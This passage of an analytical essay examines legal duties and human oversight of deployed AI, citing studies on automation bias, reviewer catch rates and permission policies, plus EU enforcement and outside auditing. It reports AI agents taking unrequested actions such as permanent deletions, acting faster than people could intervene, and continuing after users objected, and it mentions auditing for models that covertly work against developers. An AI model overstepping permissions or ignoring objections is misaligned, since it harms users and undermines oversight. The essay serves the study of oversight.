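The second hospital's position also depends on how the vendor described the chatbot. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials indicated that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the vendor's documents showed the chatbot sorting emergency patients, the vendor might already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the hospital could argue that it had not changed the chatbot's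 purpose. A hospital would be wise to keep a copy of those documents from the day of purchase.

### Whether deployers must carry out the oversight

Under the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, by building the means of oversight into the product or specifying measures for the deployer to take. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act leaves a gap because it doesn't require deployers to implement those specified measures. In their reading, deployers' duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and their duty to monitor only requires them to observe passively and suspend use when a risk appears. They find this hard to justify, since deployers are closest to what the system does in the world.

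Their main concern is AI agents, which may take many actions before anyone checks them. The problem would be less acute for an assistant whose drafts are held for a nurse to review, but the legal question is the same. If the vendor specifies that a nurse must read every draft before the patient sees it, is the hospital legally required to arrange that?

The wording suggests that the hospital must carry out the provider's oversight measures. Article 26 requires the hospital to take measures to ensure that it follows the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in those instructions. If the provider has complied, a hospital that lets drafts go straight to patients is ignoring the instructions. The third paragraph of Article 26 supports this reading, because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of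 implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This phrase doesn't itself create a duty, but it would make little sense if deployers were free to ignore the measures.

The claim that deployers need not implement the measures at all therefore seems too strong, but it is harder to dismiss the more cautious claim that the Act does not clearly oblige them to set up complex oversight. The hospital's own measures need only be "appropriate", and it can organise its staff as it likes. Suppose the assistant produces 600 drafts a day and a proper review takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, so the hospital would need two and a half nurses working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If it assigns only one, that nurse could still formally review every draft by approving most of them after a glance. An authority could object that the nurse lacks the "necessary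 support", but the law doesn't specify how much support is necessary, so the authority would have to decide.

Much therefore depends on how the vendor writes its instructions. A requirement that a nurse read each draft for two minutes is easy to check, while "appropriate clinical supervision" could describe almost any arrangement. Strict instructions help the vendor blame the hospital after an accident, but they make the product more expensive to run, and a competitor with vaguer instructions may win the contract. The hospital's duty to monitor also depends on the instructions, so vague wording weakens it too. Regulators could reduce this problem by checking the instructions before the product goes on sale, and the authority in charge of the market could ask the vendor how many drafts it expects one nurse to review.

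### Duties under data-protection law

The hospital also has duties that the Omnibus did not postpone. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a hospital that puts patients' records into an assistant will normally be a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection, explains that a controller's duties continue for as long as it processes the data, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

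Article 25 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 25 of the AI Act) requires the controller to adopt technical and organisational measures against risks to people's rights. If the assistant becomes less accurate after a model update, the hospital must prevent this from harming patients. It could obtain a better version or stop using the current one for the most dangerous complaints. Article 32 covers security, for example when an attacker finds a way to extract patients' data. Under both articles, the measures required depend on the state of the art, their cost, the circumstances of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm would be. The hospital need not invent new safeguards, but if no proven measure makes the risk acceptable, it may have to stop using the assistant.

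The training text goes too far in claiming that the AI Act does not require deployers to adopt any measures of their own, since Article 26 requires them to suspend a dangerous system. Still, it identifies a GDPR duty that helps with the gap in oversight. A reviewer may be afraid to overrule the system because they would fall behind with their work or anger a manager. The organisation has to address that fear even if it cannot alter the software. The GDPR therefore gives the hospital a reason to staff the review properly, regardless of the vendor's instructions.

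The text also covers software updates. If the vendor releases a fix for a known fault and the hospital delays installing it, the hospital may breach its duty to adopt suitable measures. The hospital is then partly responsible for correcting the fault, although only the vendor could write the fix.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing can also obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. These rights would probably apply if the assistant alone refused a patient an emergency appointment, but probably not if a nurse genuinely considered each case. Advice to stay at home is harder to classify, because the patient can ignore it. The GDPR protects people in connection with their personal data and is not a general patient safety law, so these rules don't cover everything that can go wrong.

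### Whether deployers know enough

The main objection is that most deployers can't judge what they are buying. A hospital doesn't know what data the developer trained the model on, how the model behaves in unusual cases or what the next version will change. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model developers generally have more expertise and resources, while vendors and deployers understand the setting better. They also cite ordinary software in the United States, where suppliers sometimes left customers to manage risks they had little practical control over.

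New and Castro reply that a company without the necessary expertise can hire an outside specialist to examine the code under a confidentiality agreement. They also argue that operators who are held accountable will demand better products and refuse those that lack the necessary controls, so developers will have to improve their products or lose customers. In their example, a company discovers that its hiring software is racially biased and tells others, and no other company buys it.

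New and Castro assert that this would happen but don't test it. Their claim depends partly on the buyer being able to detect the fault. Suppose one triage assistant makes a serious mistake in 1% of conversations and its rival in 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the conventional 5% significance level, a hospital would have to review about 4,700 conversations with each product. At 20 a day, that would take nearly eight months per product, and by then both vendors might have changed the underlying model. An outside specialist could test faster, but reading a large language model's code reveals little about the answers it will give patients.

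The buyer also needs other systems to choose from. The Center for Data Innovation itself reported that more than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor's tools to screen CVs. It cited research showing that when several employers share one screening tool, their hiring decisions can become worse overall, even if the tool is more accurate than the alternatives. A shared tool can wrongly reject the same good candidate at every employer that uses it, whereas separate tools would give that candidate another chance. No single employer can correct this by using the tool more carefully. The Center said that nobody had studied whether sharing systems would harm or benefit hospitals, but a patient who sought a second opinion from another hospital with the same assistant might well get the same wrong answer.

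Deploying organisations also do not always have a strong incentive to demand accurate software. A bank does, because it loses money when it wrongly refuses good borrowers. New and Castro concede that this pressure is weak when someone else bears the loss, as when a parole system mistakenly keeps a person in prison, and they accept stricter rules for some government uses. A hospital is somewhere in between, because it cares about its patients and its reputation but may never learn about a patient who followed bad advice and went elsewhere.

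Refusing to buy is more realistic when the law requires vendors to disclose what buyers need to know. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how that accuracy was measured. A small hospital can compare two of these statements much more easily than it can run its own trial, although it has to trust the figures or find someone to check them. So the argument for making deployers responsible depends on developers also having duties, at least to test their products and publish the results.

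The objection is much weaker against duties concerning the hospital's own conduct. A hospital does not need to know how a model works to give a nurse enough time to read the drafts, or to switch off the assistant when patients it told to wait start arriving by ambulance.

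## The case for relying on the person who uses or reviews the output

A nurse who approves an AI-drafted message telling a patient with chest pain to book an appointment is making a clinical decision. She would have to answer for that decision if the advice had come from a textbook or a junior colleague, and people who favor relying on the reviewer see no reason to treat software differently. The same argument applies to a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted court filing.

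The nurse can also check things that nobody else in the chain can. The vendor's engineers will never speak to the patient, but she can ring him, hear that he is short of breath and learn that his father died of a heart attack at 50. She would have less reason to ring if she could blame the software.

This approach needs little new law. Regulators can already revoke the licences of doctors, nurses and lawyers, and they know how to judge whether a professional took reasonable care.

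The argument is much weaker for the patient, who is also a user. He asked the assistant because he didn't know what his chest pain meant, so he would struggle to check the answer. The argument therefore applies mainly to people whose job includes checking.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have tested this approach more publicly than most professions, because language models sometimes invent court cases and lawyers have filed them.

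In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applied its existing rules of conduct to generative AI. A lawyer must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, and must check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool by comparing its summaries of a sample of contracts with the originals may not need to reread the whole set. If a filing cites a case that doesn't exist, the lawyer must correct it. Managers must set policies and train their staff. The opinion is only advice, but most American states model their binding rules on the association's.

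In June 2025, the English High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, 18 of 45 citations were to non-existent cases. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if somebody else did the research. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. It also told heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, and said that courts would ask about those steps in future cases.

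American courts have become stricter too. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over invented citations, because she thought fines no longer deterred lawyers enough. That September a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, and by early November 2025 it contained about 500 decisions.

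These decisions make it clear who is responsible for an invented citation, but they don't show that the threat of punishment makes people check. American courts have fined lawyers for invented citations since 2023, and the cases have kept coming. But Charlotin's count can't be read as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Many of the invented citations also came from people who represented themselves and had no licence to lose.

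An invented citation is also about the easiest error to check. A lawyer can search a database and know within a minute or two whether the case exists, but the nurse cannot look up whether the patient's pain comes from his heart. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. So review is probably harder in the hospital than the lawyers' record suggests.

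### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

The EU AI Act describes in Article 14 what a person who oversees a high-risk system should be able to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it
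- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

For the nurse, this would mean knowing, for example, that the assistant handles children's symptoms badly, and being able to discard a draft or switch the assistant off. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

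Article 14 covers what the overseer is able to do, but an overseer with those abilities can still fail. The nurse might approve the wrong draft even if the vendor supplies a clear warning and a working stop button. The item on automation bias seems especially optimistic, because it depends on people being able to resist the bias once they know about it.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A recent trial tested that assumption on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, each physician worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to error-free suggestions and the rest to suggestions with serious clinical errors planted in them. About 70% of both groups consulted the chatbot. The physicians exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly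 lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had taken the course and could ignore the tool.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers built up trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. A hospital would presumably stop using a product that was wrong that often, so the figures are better evidence of how people react to bad advice than of how many patients it would harm.

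In hiring, a person usually makes the final decision, at least officially. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), examined how well such review works. In the study, 528 people each screened candidates for four jobs, with four minutes per job to choose three of five men to interview. Two of the men were white, two with similar qualifications belonged to another racial group, and the fifth was unqualified.

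Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or the recommendations favoured neither group. When the researchers made the recommendations favour one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring made no difference. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor could still be swayed in some conditions.

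This kind of error is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so any choice among them was defensible, and the bias appeared only in the pattern across many choices. A recruiter could carefully review one shortlist at a time and never notice the bias, because detecting it requires adding up the results.

Reviewers of AI agents have a slightly different task, which is to approve or refuse the agent's proposed actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent that sorted an inbox and arranged a trip. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the task. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

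The 34 participants who had to approve every action individually let through 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were probably harmless, because 30 of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many real travellers would welcome. Without that call, the share falls to 32%. The agent was also imaginary, so nobody lost money or files through a careless approval. Still, participants spent only about eight seconds on each action, and a third of them approved the permanent deletion.

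Programmers did no better with mistakes they had to find themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

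Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A supervisor would therefore have learned little by asking these reviewers whether they had checked the work properly. The catch rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a reviewer who is good at catching one type of mistake may miss nearly all mistakes of another type.

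### Where review helped

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and only one doing worse. Overall, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

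They also resisted some bad advice. When CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The citations, which are supposed to help people check an answer, also made wrong answers more convincing here.

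The study shows that AI can help doctors, but judging whether doctors are a good check on AI requires comparing doctors who use the AI with the AI alone. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the physicians got right with its help. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right.

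A trial in lung pathology seems to have had a similar result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists with AI assistance changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of 5,264 readings. The model was wrong in 2.3%, but about 8.7% of the assisted readings were still wrong. If these two error rates use the same standard, the pathologists must often have rejected good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial from this year, in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

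Human review can still be useful. In the dermatology study, the physicians and CORA worked from the same written question, whereas the nurse can ring the patient and learn something the assistant never knew. The study therefore didn't test what may be the reviewer's greatest advantage. But its results suggest that hospitals shouldn't assume that adding a reviewer makes a good system safer.

### Three hundred proposals a day

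The reviewer's workload matters as much as her skill. Suppose she must approve or reject 300 of an AI system's proposals in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, she has only 1.6 minutes for each. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, she has to catch six errors a day at that pace.

| Share of wrong proposals she catches | Caught per day | Passed per day | Passed in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
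| 30% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 600 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 | 150 |

The experiments suggest that the first two rows are more realistic than the third. The dermatology physicians corrected 34% of CORA's wrong answers, the programmers resolved 39% of the hidden defects, and Yan's participants blocked 60% of unrequested actions when they had to approve each one. None of these figures predicts how a triage nurse would perform, because a nurse has different training and much more at stake.

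These rates may overestimate how well people would review a system that is wrong only 2% of the time. In the programming study, the agent's code was defective in four tasks out of six, which should keep people alert. A person who has approved 49 good drafts in a row has less reason to check the fiftieth carefully. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI system's work at first, then deciding it was doing a good job and letting it work unchecked.

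The programmers also took longer when they resolved a hidden defect, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, versus 5.8 when they missed it. At 10.8 minutes per proposal, the reviewer would check 44 a day, so the employer would need seven reviewers to check 300 proposals a day.

She can also reject proposals that are correct. If she rejects 2% of the 294 correct ones, she will introduce about six errors a day, as many as the system made. Whether that matters depends on the work. A nurse who sends a patient to hospital needlessly wastes an afternoon, but if she wrongly tells him to stay at home, he may die.

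### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection to relying on reviewers in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

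One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They still received much of the blame. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practise because of automation.

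The nurse with 300 drafts could easily end up in the same position. The vendor's instructions require her to review every draft, as does the hospital's policy. When a patient dies, the log shows that she clicked "approve" after 40 seconds. The vendor can point to its instructions and the hospital to its policy, but neither document mentions that she didn't have time to review every draft carefully.

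With AI agents, a reviewer may have no chance to act, or may notice a mistake and be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases of failure between people and AI systems by type. In 60 of them, nobody could intervene in time, for instance because the agent finished a consequential action faster than a person could react, or didn't pause for approval. In another 42, somebody noticed the problem and tried to stop the system or hand the task to a person, but failed. In 25 of these, the system continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user had objected. The cases are all known failures, so they don't show how often agents ignore their users.

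Elish's objection applies to some reviewers more than others. The solicitor in the second English case had the citations and could have looked them up, so it is hard to see him as a victim of automation. The nurse had 1.6 minutes and no sure way to check. Courts also sometimes look beyond the person closest to the mistake. The judges in *Ayinde* also addressed the lawyers' managers, and a Florida jury in 2025 divided the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver who was using its Autopilot. A fair rule would hold reviewers responsible for the mistakes that a competent person could have caught with the same time, information and authority.

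### What makes review work

Defenders of human review reply that most of these problems come from bad working conditions, which employers can fix. The evidence is stronger for some fixes than for others.

Skill in the work itself helps people catch an AI's mistakes more than training or experience in AI does. A course on AI did not protect the 44 physicians, and in the programming study, people with more experience of AI agents caught no more defects than others. But beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions better than novices. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which the more senior ones were far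 less prone to automation bias, but the study was too small to be relied on alone. For the hospital, this means an experienced triage nurse is a better reviewer than a junior one with a certificate in AI. However, nurses may not gain that experience if the assistant does most of the triage.

Feedback may help too. The programmers saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though they may just have got used to the exercise. A visible failure also seemed to make them briefly more attentive. They resolved 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. With such small numbers, the difference could be partly luck. If the effect is real, a hospital could plant known errors among the drafts, much as airport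 security projects images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. This would keep nurses alert and, more importantly, let the hospital measure what share of errors they catch.

More time would probably help, but the programming study can't prove it, because participants spent some of the extra minutes fixing defects they had already found. Before launch, a hospital can test whether a nurse really has the authority to stop the assistant by having someone try it in the middle of a conversation.

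The most promising remedy is probably to review fewer cases. Suppose the software sends the reviewer only the 60 of the 300 proposals that it rates least certain, so she now has eight minutes for each. If those 60 include five of the six wrong ones and she catches 80% of them, she stops four and two get through, which is better than checking all 300 at a catch rate of 60%. But if the software flags only two of the six, at least four will get through, even if she catches both. In general, the share of errors caught is *s* × *c*, where *s* is the share of wrong proposals that the software flags and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate among them.

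AI systems differ in how much human review they need to reach a given reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. For 300 proposals, that is about 118 reviews for the first system and 89 for the second. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference. A hospital would have to review a larger share, because 76% would be far too low for triage.

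A related approach is to have the system withhold its advice when it is unsure, so that people have to think for themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this lessened the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. In triage, a false negative can be a missed heart attack, so this side effect could outweigh the benefit.

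Showing people fewer approval requests didn't make them stricter in Yan's experiment. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, about the same as the group that saw everything. They weren't told why these actions needed their approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, recommends that requests state what an action would do and whether it could be reversed. It also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a system shouldn't treat it as permission for future actions.

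In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that much of the oversight of agents that act continuously should happen before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and deals with dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. Instead, she would set rules in advance about what the agent may do, what it must never do and when it must ask her. Afterwards she would inspect its work and revise the rules. They argue that she should answer for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. She would have a moral duty to explain herself to the people affected, which is less than a legal duty to pay them.

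Setting rules in advance gives the overseer more power than a stream of approval requests, but only if she uses it. A third group in Yan's experiment could write such rules before the agent began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up for approval. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than the group that decided everything case by case.

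People with more experience of the work might write better rules. In the hospital, the head of the emergency department could decide that every mention of chest pain goes to a nurse, and that no nurse gets more than 60 drafts in a shift. The nurse would then have a fair chance of catching the mistakes she is responsible for. The department head would be responsible for the rules, including any dangerous symptom they omit.

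## The case for oversight by regulators, auditors and other outsiders

A department head who discovers that her rules omitted a dangerous symptom has reasons to correct them quietly. If she reports the omission, the hospital may have to suspend the assistant, and a patient's lawyer may ask to see her report. The nurse who approved the bad advice could lose their licence. The vendor could lose other customers, and its legal deadline for reporting starts only when it learns of an incident, so it will have less to report if it investigates less. Problems can go unreported even if all of these people are honest, because each may give themselves the benefit of the doubt.

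People who favour outside oversight argue that if everyone in the chain loses something when a fault comes to light, someone without that stake should also look for faults. In the DseWiki case, the public learned from outside researchers what OpenAI's agents had been doing.

Outsiders can also add up harm across products. Suppose five vendors build triage assistants on the same model, and each normally expects one death a year among patients whom its assistant told to wait. In the year after a model update, each has three. If such deaths occur independently, a vendor that expects one will see three or more in about 8% of years by chance, so each vendor could reasonably blame bad luck. But together they have 15 deaths instead of the expected five, and chance alone would produce a total that high about once in 4,400 years. Only someone who hears from all five vendors can add up the deaths,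 and the vendors are competitors with no duty to tell each other or the model's developer.

### Linking use, incidents and effects

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes the information a government would need for such calculations. It would need to know which companies build on which models, and in which sectors and places. The model developers and cloud companies that host the models have most of this information. The government would also need to know how people use these companies' products and how often they misuse them, which the vendors can record. It would also need reports of harm and near misses, and research on slower effects such as lost jobs. Much of that evidence is scattered among users and affected people.

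*Position*, a paper by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that governments should collect all this and link it so that they can trace effects back to particular uses of AI. In the chest-pain case, an authority with only death records would see a few more people dying of heart attacks at home and have no reason to suspect software. With only the vendors' logs, it would see more advice to wait but not know whether the advice was wrong. With both, plus a list of products that run on the updated model, it could see that deaths rose among patients of the hospitals that used those products, and only after the update.

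Governments already collect sensitive commercial data in other fields. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers and publishes it for economic research. They also take seriously the privacy objection that a government that scanned people's conversations with AI would limit their political freedom, so one option they mention is to monitor only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

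A hospital would fall into that group, but its patients' conversations are extremely private. Counts would be enough for much of the monitoring. The vendor could report how many patients mentioned chest pain and what share of them the assistant told to wait, separately for each version of the model, without sharing any transcripts. Matching advice to deaths is harder because someone has to identify each patient. A health authority that already holds death records could do the matching and share only the totals.

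It is less certain whether linked monitoring would reduce harm. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that monitoring has worked unevenly in other fields. Accident investigations sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, and incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. An authority that learns of the 15 deaths would still need the power to require someone to fix the model.

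### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents are a much simpler form of outside monitoring. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020. Its editors check the submissions, most of which are news articles, and group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI.

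Both databases therefore depend heavily on journalists. A man who dies at home of a heart attack rarely makes the news, and if his family doesn't know he consulted a chatbot, no story will mention AI. Near misses get even less coverage. The databases also can't provide a failure rate. A chatbot with 40 entries may be no more dangerous than one with four if ten times as many people use it.

If two lists of incidents are independent, comparing them gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and ten appear on both. The second list includes ten of the first list's 60, or a sixth. If it includes a sixth of all incidents, there were about 300, of which the two lists together contain only 100. But two lists compiled from the same newspapers will overlap more than independent ones, so the estimate will be too low. Hospital records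 or mandatory company reports would make a much better second list.

The AI Office has begun to collect reports from people other than the developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The channel could help with the gap in reporting between vendors and model developers. If the triage vendor suspects that a model update caused the bad advice, it can tell the model's regulator directly.

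### Who supervises the hospital's assistant

In the EU, national authorities supervise most AI systems, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models through the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus changed this division in July 2026. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office is now the only supervisor of an AI system's provider in two situations: when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, and when the system is a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one.

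The rule on common ownership has exceptions. National authorities still oversee products covered by EU product-safety law, systems for critical infrastructure, certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions, and those used in the administration of justice.

| Who makes the triage assistant | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A vendor, using another company's model | National authority |
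| The model's own developer, if the assistant is not a medical device | AI Office |
| The model's own developer, if the assistant is a medical device | National authority |
| Any company, if the assistant is built into a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |

The hospital's vendor uses another company's model, so a national authority would supervise the vendor. If the assistant is a medical device, that authority would normally be the one that already supervises such devices. The exception for regulated products does not seem to extend to very large platforms, so the AI Office could end up supervising a medical device built into a search engine. The hospital itself would answer to a national authority in every case in the table, unless it belonged to the provider's corporate group.

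After the death in the chest-pain case, the national authority could order the vendor to correct its product, but only the AI Office could act against the developer that released the faulty update. The Act would require the two to work together, which could be slow. When a national authority suspects a provider the AI Office supervises of breaking the rules, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

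Reports of serious incidents could also end up in an unexpected country. A provider supervised by the AI Office reports to that office, which must promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a patient died in Portugal and the provider's representative was in Ireland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority.

### Powers and first uses

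For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can order a company to explain its system and preserve data, and it can make a company's promises binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day.

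The Commission's powers over the models themselves took effect on 2 August. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For practices that the Act bans outright, the maximum rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Since 2 December, these practices have included AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent.

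The AI Office first used its powers in August by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If an answer is inadequate, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

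OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a report by Euronews, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents about the summer's attacks and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. So the regulator did not rely only on what the companies chose to disclose, although by early December it seems to have taken no action against model developers beyond asking questions.

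The Commission may also have to defend its right to ask these questions, because lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This position is sensible, because an attack does the victim the same harm whether the model was still being tested or had been released, but the courts would have to decide whether it fits the Act's wording.

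California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Auditors inside the companies

Auditors who work inside a company can check its work directly, while a regulator that sends questions depends on the company's answers. The largest developers have recently begun to let some auditors in. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that break it.

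Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, now has access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

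METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

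OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR and three other organisations:

- Apollo Research examines whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce reviews the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.

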